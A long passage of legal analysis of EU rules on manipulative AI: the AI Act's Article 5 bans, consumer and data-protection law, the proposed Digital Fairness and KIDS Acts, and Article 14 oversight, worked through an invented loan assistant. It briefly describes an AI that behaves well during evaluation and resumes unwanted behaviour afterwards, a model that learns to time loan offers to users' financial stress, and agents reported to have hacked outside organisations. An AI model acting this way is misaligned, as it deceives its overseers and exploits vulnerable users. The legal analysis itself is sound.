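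A single overdraft before payday probably does not put someone in a specific economic situation, but several months of overdrafts and unpaid bills might. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes and dire financial circumstances with advertisements for predatory financial products. If the stress-timed model has learned to concentrate its offers on users with unmanageable debts, it resembles this algorithm even though nobody gave it a list of poor people.

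A bank does not exploit customers by considering their age or economic situation when it offers a loan, provided it complies with the relevant laws and designs the service to protect and support vulnerable people. To rely on this, the budgeting company would have to show that it uses overdraft data to help the user, for example by suggesting a payment plan with the landlord before offering any loan.

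The Commission also distinguishes deliberate targeting from accidental bias. A system that inadvertently disadvantages poor people because of biased training data is not automatically exploiting them. But a company should count as exploiting them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, yet does nothing. The team's discovery of a jump from 4% to 20% among users in difficulty therefore gives the company a strong reason to act at once.

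This may give companies a reason not to look for hidden influence, but a weaker one than it seems, because an authority can also ask what they could reasonably have foreseen. A lender that trains a model on which offers customers accept, and gives it access to overdraft data, can foresee that the model may learn to target people in debt.

When both bans could apply, the European Commission recommends choosing by the dominant feature of the case. Article 5(1)(a) fits better if the assistant writes to anyone who sounds worried late at night, and Article 5(1)(b) fits better if it mainly seeks out people with unmanageable debts. For children, disabled people and others whom Article 5(1)(b) protects, the Commission wants authorities to take more precautions when the evidence is uncertain.

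### Whether "purposefully" requires a human purpose

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" does not fit easily with liability for effects alone. A company's lawyer could argue that someone must have deliberately chosen a manipulative technique, even if they did not want the distortion it caused. On that reading, the ban would cover the deleted commission line but not the stress-timed offer, because no person chose the offer's timing.

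The text of the Act gives this argument some support. "Purposefully" should add something to "manipulative", and the high fines for breaking the ban are a reason not to stretch its wording. Recital 29 only partly supports the Commission, because it rules out a need for intent to cause significant harm but leaves open whether the ban requires intent to manipulate.

The Commission answers that the purpose can belong to the system itself. The Act defines AI systems as pursuing explicit or implicit objectives, and a system can learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain them or because human feedback rewards them. The Commission cites work by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation that nobody planned. In its reading, the word "purposefully" still limits the ban by excluding incidental manipulation, as long as the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant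 harm that is reasonably likely.

An authority could test whether the loan assistant's late-night offers are purposeful or incidental by having the company retrain a copy on data in which late-night offers work no better than others. If the copy still sends its offers late at night, the timing may just reflect when users open the app.

The Commission has the better argument overall. Lawmakers replaced "in order to" with "objective, or the effect" to cover cases without intent, and requiring human intent would protect companies that leave their choices to a training process. But the wording is ambiguous enough that a company could reasonably go to court over whether intent is required, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

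### Whether the harm threshold empties the ban

The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold for both bans high and parts of it highly subjective. Under the harm condition, a company can bypass people's judgement, change their decisions and profit from it unless the consequences are serious enough. Anyone who regards the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself will find this hard to accept. The Commission acknowledges that consumer law has no such threshold.

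The gap between significant effects and significant harm is clearest in political manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that targeting citizens with political messages based on automated profiles could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. A chatbot that secretly shifted voters' support from one candidate to another might not cause any of them financial loss or distress. The Commission mentions broader harm to society, but mostly as an addition to physical, psychological or financial harm.

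Defenders of the serious harm requirement can reply that Article 5 bans systems outright and that violations carry the Act's highest fines. Without the requirement, authorities might have to decide whether every persuasive advertisement was illegal. Lawmakers explicitly wanted to protect "common and legitimate commercial practices", including advertising that complies with the law. The harm only has to be reasonably likely, so authorities can act before anyone is hurt.

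These are good reasons for some threshold, but the ban is still not sufficient protection against hidden influence. Many of the clearest cases, such as scams, are already crimes, although Article 5 lets an authority stop the supplier of a scam system before anyone uses it. The ban also matters for companion apps and wellness chatbots, which could endanger people's health without any fraud. It does much less about ordinary commercial systems that make many people slightly worse off.

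Suppose the budgeting app has a million users and deleting the commission line produces two extra loans per 100 users. Those 20,000 loans cost borrowers €1.8 million in total, but only €90 each (all figures are invented). The law refers to significant harm to a "group of persons". The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case".

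The Commission therefore seems to think that scale can make serious individual harm worse but cannot turn trivial losses into significant harm. This avoids treating every successful advertising campaign as dangerous. But it leaves the Act's reference to groups with little independent meaning, and AI systems are particularly good at earning small amounts from many people. A court could plausibly decide that taking €1.8 million from a group through manipulation does that group significant harm. Until a court rules on this, companies should not assume that small losses fall outside the ban, and users should not rely on the ban to recover them.

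### Whether authorities can prove a covert technique

The evidence available depends on the technique. A flashed image is easy to find but hard to connect with an important decision, because the research on such stimuli is weak. If a system learns when to make an offer, a trial can measure the effect, but the pattern is visible only in the company's data.

The European Commission makes proof somewhat easier by accepting an objective assessment based on scientific methods and available information about the system's real effects. It also writes that a system's opacity "may affect the conclusion" about causation, but does not say in whose favour. If opacity helped the defence, the company would benefit from not knowing what its own system had learned. It would be fairer to treat a company's failure to test for a foreseeable risk as evidence that it did not take suitable precautions.

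The Commission's examples of deception include an AI system that recognises when someone is evaluating it, behaves well during the evaluation and resumes the unwanted behaviour afterwards. Inspectors' own tests may miss such behaviour, so an authority investigating the loan assistant should ask for records of real conversations and past trials as well as chatting with it.

### Fines and enforcement

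A company that violates Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower of the two. If the loan assistant's owner has a turnover of €4 million (an invented figure), the maximum is €280,000. The 20,000 extra loans described above would earn it €500,000 in commission, so the fine alone might not deter it. Authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, which could cost more.

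National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans in most cases, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for EU institutions. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. If a case affects several countries, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other authorities, and the Commission can decide whether the system is illegal. This procedure is meant to prevent one country from banning a system that another allows.

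Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but many were late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that only eight states had notified the Commission of a single contact point by March 2026. Denmark still had no route for complaints in August 2026, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the newspaper B.T.

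The Commission's AI Office can now also act against banned practices in the systems it supervises. Its detailed procedure for fining platform and model operators was still a draft in October 2026. Under that draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The loan assistant's owner is neither a large platform nor the developer of the underlying model, so its national authority would probably handle the case.

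A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5, according to an earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. As of early December 2026, no decision or investigation under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) is publicly known, though authorities may have opened cases without announcing them. The Act's first major enforcement test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and does not involve manipulation.

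The lack of cases does not show that companies comply, because authorities started late, covert influence is hard for users to report, and the harm threshold excludes many complaints. It also means that nobody has tested the Commission's interpretation of "purposefully", "effect" or "significant harm" against a company that disputes it.

Lawmakers can also change the list of bans. The ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). If the manipulation ban proves too narrow, lawmakers could amend it in the same way.

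## Checking consumer, platform and child-protection law

A loan that costs a user €90 probably does too little harm to fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which applies only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Several other EU laws have no such condition, so authorities can use them against influence that costs each person very little, as long as it falls within the area the law covers, such as advertising, selling, personal data or online platforms.

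### Rules already in force

The EU has banned subliminal advertising on television since 1989. The ban is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, and it also covers on-demand services and the advertisements that video-sharing platforms sell. A brand name flashed in a single frame of a commercial breaks the ban whether or not anyone saw it, bought anything or came to harm. The evidence for such effects is so weak that a regulator who had to prove one would almost always lose. But the directive does not define a subliminal technique, and the ban applies only to images, with or without sound, so it does not cover the loan assistant's written offers.

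The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much broader and applies to nearly everything a business does to promote or sell something to consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care people can reasonably expect from a trader) and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. Material distortion means almost the same as in the AI Act, but the Directive does not require proof of significant harm, so a €90 loan can be enough.

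Two of the directive's more specific prohibitions apply to the loan assistant. Traders mislead by omission if they leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or if they do not disclose their commercial intent when it is not clear from the context. Staff probably did both when they deleted the commission line. The invented loan trial is good evidence that the information mattered.

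The other prohibition concerns aggressive practices, which significantly impair people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Authorities consider, among other things, whether the trader exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An offer that arrives at two in the morning after an overdraft could fit that description. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune, and the owner of the stress-timed assistant can say that nobody on its staff knew about it. An authority could answer that the company's system had the overdraft and the worried messages in its data. The directive leaves open whether a company counts as aware of something that only its model has detected.

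The average-consumer test suits hidden influence better than it once seemed to, because the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. The Court describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, someone who might be expected to see through most tricks. Its November 2024 ruling concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered customers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The Court also held that offering the two products together is not unfair in all circumstances, so an authority still has to show that a particular presentation distorts decisions. A randomised trial is one of the best ways to do that.

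A newer rule, Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, applies specifically to financial services sold at a distance. Since June 2026, it has prohibited traders from using online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions. It is currently the most direct prohibition that applies to a loan sold in an app.

The GDPR is most useful against the stress-timed offer. Article 5 requires companies to process personal data fairly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says this means, among other things, that companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. The budgeting company could justify reading its users' accounts to help them budget, but it would struggle to defend using an overdraft to find when a user is least likely to refuse a loan. A regulator needs records of which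 data the model used, but it does not need an experiment showing that anyone borrowed as a result. The company has to demonstrate its own compliance.

Regulators have already punished manipulative design as unfair processing of personal data under the GDPR. In September 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because pop-ups had steered children towards making their accounts and videos public. But the GDPR's fairness requirement concerns the use of personal data, so it offers little protection when every user gets the same misleading text. It would mostly not cover the deleted commission line.

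Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, resembles a general ban on dark patterns. Online platforms may not deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, or otherwise materially distort or impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule applies even if nobody buys anything or loses money. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for the blue tick that many users took as a sign of a verified identity.

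However, Article 25 covers only platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public, and it exempts most small companies. It also excludes every practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR covers. Those two laws cover most selling and nearly all use of personal data, which leaves Article 25 a fairly narrow range of practices, such as using a needlessly confusing form for reporting illegal content. Article 25 does not cover the loan assistant, because a chatbot that sends private messages to each user is not a platform.

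### Cases on addictive platform design

The Commission has mostly used other parts of the Digital Services Act against feeds that keep people scrolling. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their design creates, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.

The first such case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. TikTok withdrew the rewards in the EU and promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August 2024.

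The case about TikTok's main app has taken longer. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. In its view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission thought TikTok might have to change the app's basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scrolling. TikTok has the right to respond to these findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

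Since May 2024, the Commission has also been investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions proceedings against Snapchat on the same design question.

In these cases the Commission has to prove that the company failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly or to do enough about it. It does not have to prove that a feature changed a particular user's decision or made anyone ill. This standard suits slow and hidden influence much better, because a company that never looked for compulsive use has already broken the rule. But the duty applies only to the largest services, and the TikTok case took two years to reach preliminary findings.

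### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply to companies of every size. The Commission points out in the explanatory memorandum that the 2005 directive predates the attention economy and personalised selling. A review it published in 2024 had found the principles of consumer law still sound, but also gaps and legal uncertainty. The proposal would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance, applies directly in all 27 member states and adds a chapter on digital practices.

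The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others had told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, partly agrees in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, accepting that consumer law often does prohibit deceptive design. But regulators have had to establish unfairness through complicated legal assessments, and the practices have kept spreading. This is a good argument for clearer rules, but also an argument for enforcing the existing ones.

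#### The general ban and the blacklist

Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which does not cover most companies. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

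The word "otherwise" could cause arguments because it suggests that deceiving and manipulating people are themselves ways of materially distorting their behaviour. If so, an authority might have to show a likely effect on decisions in every case. If deception and manipulation are separate grounds, the authority could act against the stress-timed offer by showing how the system times it, without measuring how many more people borrow. A cautious company should assume that either kind of evidence could count against it.

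The proposal lists 62 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The ten include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. An authority would only have to prove that the company used a listed practice, not that the practice was unfair. If the loan assistant told users who declined that responsible people plan ahead, a few screenshots might be enough proof.

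The Commission could itself add dark patterns to the list by delegated act. The Parliament or the Council could block the addition, but neither would have to pass a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this but want the power to cover the whole list, since unfair practices also change offline. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises the opposite concern, that the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and an outright ban may be one of them.

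Even a list that the Commission updates every year would do little about influence that a system learns. Each entry has to describe a practice that looks much the same at many companies, such as a pre-ticked box. An offer timed to a consumer's stress has no distinctive wording or layout, and the model may switch it from two in the morning to Sunday evenings next month if that works better. An authority would have to use the general ban against it, with evidence from the company's data.

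#### Vulnerable users

The 2005 directive lets authorities judge a practice from the point of view of a vulnerable group, but it defines vulnerability by infirmity, age or credulity, which leaves out debt. The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal sees this change as a sign that vulnerability is no longer a sufficient test, because tiredness, loneliness or a bad week can also change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

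Both have a point, but about different users. A user with an eviction notice would gain protection, but one who is only tired and €40 overdrawn might not, although the loan assistant can detect that state just as easily and profit from it. The DSA Observatory (2026) had argued in May for recognising a structural asymmetry between companies and consumers, which would remove the need to sort users into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. That would protect more people, but companies would find it harder to know in advance which personalised offers were lawful.

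The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban personalised advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data such as health information. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article leaves that part out. An overdraft is not sensitive data in the legal sense, so a company could still target people who are overdrawn unless another rule stopped it. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) criticises the proposal as too gentle on personalised advertising and addictive features. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) notes that some of the restrictions would protect only minors.

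#### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 would cover features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) adds persistent prompts that can encourage excessive spending, which might include the loan assistant's unsolicited offers. The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a feature could break the rules without selling anything.

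Companies would have to let users turn these features off. In February, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had proposed stricter rules. Features that reward people for spending time or money would be off until the user chose them, and addictive design that removed natural stopping points or used emotional profiling would be presumed unfair unless the company could show otherwise. The Commission considered making attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

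A short calculation helps to judge this choice. Let $w$ be the share of users who would prefer a feature off, and $a$ the share who ever change a setting to the one they prefer. With an off switch, $w(1-a)$ of all users keep a feature they do not want. If it is off by default, $(1-w)(1-a)$ go without one they do want. Suppose that keeping an unwanted feature costs a user $h$ and missing a wanted one costs $b$. Off by default is then better for users if

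$$w\,h>(1-w)\,b,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad w>\frac{b}{b+h}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, off is the better default once more than half of users would prefer the feature off. If losing an hour of sleep to autoplay is three times as bad as having to press "play" (an invented ratio), the threshold falls to a quarter. The Commission's reason about consumer experience amounts to claiming that $w$ is small or $b$ is large. That may be true of autoplay in a music app, but it is harder to believe of a chatbot that pleads with users not to leave.

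Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted features that users opt into. This does not show that $w$ exceeds a half, because people who already want a law are not typical users. The Commission could settle the question for a particular feature by requiring a trial in which a random group of users starts with it off.

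Another objection is that companies could make off switches as tiresome as cookie banners, leading people to blame the law. Article 29 of the proposal partly answers this by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. A company that buried the switch under five menus would breach it. But the article does not help users who never look for a switch because they do not notice how the feature affects them.

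Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company could use the switch as a defence, arguing that anyone who left a manipulative feature on had accepted it. The proposal should explicitly rule out this defence.

#### AI agents

Articles 26 and 27 would regulate software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention, such as an agent that buys things for its user. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it could also cover simpler tools that follow fixed rules. According to the law firm Bristows, which Dolejš cites, a system would be covered even if the user approves each purchase.

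When first using the agent, the consumer would have to choose whether to approve every contract, approve only certain kinds (for example, those above a maximum price), or let the agent conclude contracts alone. The trader offering the agent would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, and the consumer could change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the consumer basic information, including the price and the other trader's identity.

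The loan assistant would be covered if it could take out the loan once the user agreed. Users could guard against unwanted loans by choosing to approve each contract themselves, but this would help much less if the assistant offered them bad options. If it never mentioned paying the rent later, the user would approve or refuse the loan without learning of that alternative. The law professor Christoph Busch warns that agents could become "double agents", and the proposal includes a duty to inform consumers that is meant to prevent this. An agent that earns €25 from a lender while advising the borrower fits his description.

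#### Fines and timing

The Commission can currently coordinate national authorities in consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). Under the new package, it could investigate large cross-border cases directly and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It could do this only under rules that apply directly, which is a main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation. For cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

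For the loan assistant's owner, a fine of 6% of its hypothetical turnover would be €240,000, which would deter it no more than the AI Act's maximum of €280,000. An order to repay customers may matter more in this case.

The Commission estimates that the package could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 per person for a population of about 450 million. Losses this small would rarely count as significant harm under the AI Act, so even if the estimate is only roughly right, it supports having a second law without that threshold.

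None of this is law yet, and the Parliament and the Council have to negotiate it first. According to *A New Era of Digital Fairness* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, a final act could enter into force by late 2027. The rules would apply 12 months later, so companies would probably not have to comply before late 2028. Existing exceptions that let member states adopt stricter rules for financial services would remain, so the loan assistant might still face different rules in different countries.

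### The EU KIDS Act and dependence that develops slowly

On 17 September 2026, two months before it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act to protect children online. Among other things, the act would restrict design likely to create emotional dependence on AI companions and general chatbots. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the two proposals are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU law. As with the Digital Fairness Act, the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the EU KIDS Act.

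Including general chatbots makes sense because a child can start confiding in a chatbot that the family installed for homework. It also stops providers from avoiding the rule by not calling their product a companion. But a provider would have to know whether its design is *likely* to create dependence, and it cannot find that out from a test that lasts an afternoon.

In the best-known trial on this question, Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025 and randomly assigned the kind of voice and conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have caused the dependence, or growing dependence may have led to heavier use.

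To separate the two, a provider should randomly assign the feature it suspects. One group of new users could get a chatbot that sends affectionate messages unprompted, and the other the same chatbot without them. The provider should ask both groups, at the start and every month, whether they have tried to cut down and failed, whether they become distressed when the service is down, and whether they see friends less often than before. These questions measure dependence better than time spent does, since people also spend hours on things that are good for them. The provider should also ask people who have stopped using the product, because the feature may have affected who stayed.

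The length of the trial matters a great deal. Suppose that a fraction $k$ of users who are not yet dependent become so each month. After $m$ months, the dependent share is

$$D(m)=1-(1-k)^m$$

The table uses invented values of $k$, 1% with the affectionate messages and 0.5% without them. The group sizes come from the same formula as in the loan trial.

| Length | Dependent, with messages | Dependent, without | Users needed per group | Extra cases the trial causes |
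|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,660 | 23 |
| 6 months | 5.9% | 3.0% | 790 | 23 |
| 12 months | 11.4% | 5.8% | 400 | 22 |

A longer trial needs far fewer people and, on these assumptions, does not make more of them dependent. It can also detect effects that a short one cannot. If nobody becomes dependent before the third month, a one-month trial will detect no dependence however many people take part. The drawback is that the provider may have replaced the model twice before the results of a year-long trial arrive. The provider should therefore test the feature rather than the model version, and permanently keep a small group of people without the feature.

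A provider should not run this trial on children, because it would deliberately expose them to a suspected harm. It could test adults first, but teenagers may react more strongly, so a good result in adults does not show that the product is safe for teenagers. If children already use the feature, the provider can gradually reduce it for a random group and check whether they sleep more and spend more time with friends. Simulated users work reasonably well for finding flattery or pressure in a transcript, but they are no use here because they cannot become dependent.

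### Companion chatbots in California and China

California and China regulate chatbots that people form relationships with. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes bots that only provide customer service. China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The table compares the Californian law with the Chinese draft, which was more ambitious in almost every respect.

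| Technique | California | China, as drafted in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users it is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled; always tell known minors | Tell all users clearly that they are talking to an AI |
| Reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, this is not a human | For everyone, after two hours of continuous use |
| Design bans | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for minors | No design aimed at replacing social contact or causing dependence; no emotional traps; no obstructing users who want to leave |
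| Crisis duties | A published procedure for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services | A human takes over if a user announces suicide or self-harm, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |

Disclosure is the weakest of these protections against emotional dependence, because people who talk to a companion app usually know it is an AI. Reminders can interrupt a long session, but a teenager who opens the app eleven times a day for twenty minutes each time may never see one, despite spending more than three and a half hours on it. Timing probably matters too. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, short warnings at the right moment made people less likely to follow slanted advice.

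A ban on obstructing users who want to leave would apply directly to the guilt-laden replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. California has no comparable ban. An earlier version of its bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those of slot machines, but lawmakers removed that restriction before passing it.

The Chinese draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence so that they could intervene. Providers could also use these assessments to identify desperate users and sell to them, as the stress-timed loan assistant does. If lawmakers elsewhere copy this duty, they should forbid providers to use the assessments for marketing or for training on engagement.

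California's law gives users more power to enforce it. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals. Even if both proposals passed, adults in the EU would have only one protection specific to companion chatbots, the off switch for AI interactions that encourage compulsive use.

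### The loan assistant under each EU law

The open recommendation complies with all of these laws, as long as users know that the app reads their accounts to decide which offers to show. For the other two versions, the result depends on the law. The assessments below assume that the app has adult users and sends its offers as text.

| Law | Undisclosed commission | Stress-timed offer | What an authority has to prove |
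|---|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive (in force) | Outside | Outside | A subliminal technique in audiovisual advertising |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (in force) | Probably a misleading omission | Possibly aggressive, but the company will deny that it was aware | A likely distortion of the average user's decision |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 16e (in force) | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited, if timing is part of how the company operates its interface | An interface that deceives, manipulates or impairs free decisions |
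| GDPR, fairness (in force) | Mostly outside | Probably unfair | How the company used the data; the company must show that this was fair |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (in force) | Outside | Outside | A manipulative interface on a platform, in a practice that neither consumer law nor the GDPR covers |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited by the general ban; users might also get an off switch | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or distort decisions |
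| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Outside | Outside, unless the app opens to minors and its comforting tone makes them dependent | Design likely to create emotional dependence |

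## Setting up human oversight and safeguards for users

The laws that ban manipulative practices mostly apply after a company has built a system. Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Most chatbot users have no overseer, so they depend on notices, delays and their own ability to recognise manipulation.

### What Article 14 requires

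Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider has to enable overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

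The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

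Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include a lender's credit-scoring model, which can be used to refuse someone a loan. The loan assistant, which can lead users to apply for one, is probably not covered unless it also assesses whether they can repay.

The start dates have also been postponed, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The amendment was signed on 8 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so companies only knew for certain about the postponement less than four weeks before the original deadline of 2 August.

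Even where Article 14 applies, it offers weak protection against hidden influence. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's operation and output, not the output's effect on the person who reads it. An overseer who is aware of automation bias may also still fail to resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can check that the stop button works, but this doesn't show whether the overseer would press it.

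### When a human role is only nominal

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it covers more than high-risk AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

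European data protection regulators said in guidance finalised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. Under the guidance, oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted her data, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

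In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court feared a gap in protection otherwise, because the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how it was calculated. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, according to which an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The outcome might differ for a lender that often departed from the score.

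The ruling covers which act counts as the decision, not how carefully a bank employee has to read a file. But having a human at the end of the process does not exempt the earlier steps, so an assessor can usefully measure how often the final outcome differs from the machine's proposal. A low rate could mean that the reviewer misses the machine's mistakes or that the machine is usually right. To find out, the company can add some deliberately wrong proposals and count how many the reviewer catches.

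If the loan assistant sends the lender a score, and the lender refuses nearly everyone with a low one, the score is probably a decision under Article 22. An offer is harder to classify as a decision, because users are free to decline it. But regulators gave an example close to the stress-timed offer in their 2018 guidance. They wrote that repeatedly targeting people in financial difficulty with advertisements for high-interest loans may affect them significantly, because they may sign up and fall further into debt.

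### Whether overseers correct machines

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system, and the reviewer gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

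The second flaw depends on the first, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence that people oversee machines badly. The most relevant experiment comes from the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of an investment to pay back to a lender. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

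The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources to make twelve choices, each between two of these people, as if hiring or lending to them. About a third decided alone, a third received recommendations from a fair model, and a third received them from a generic model. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

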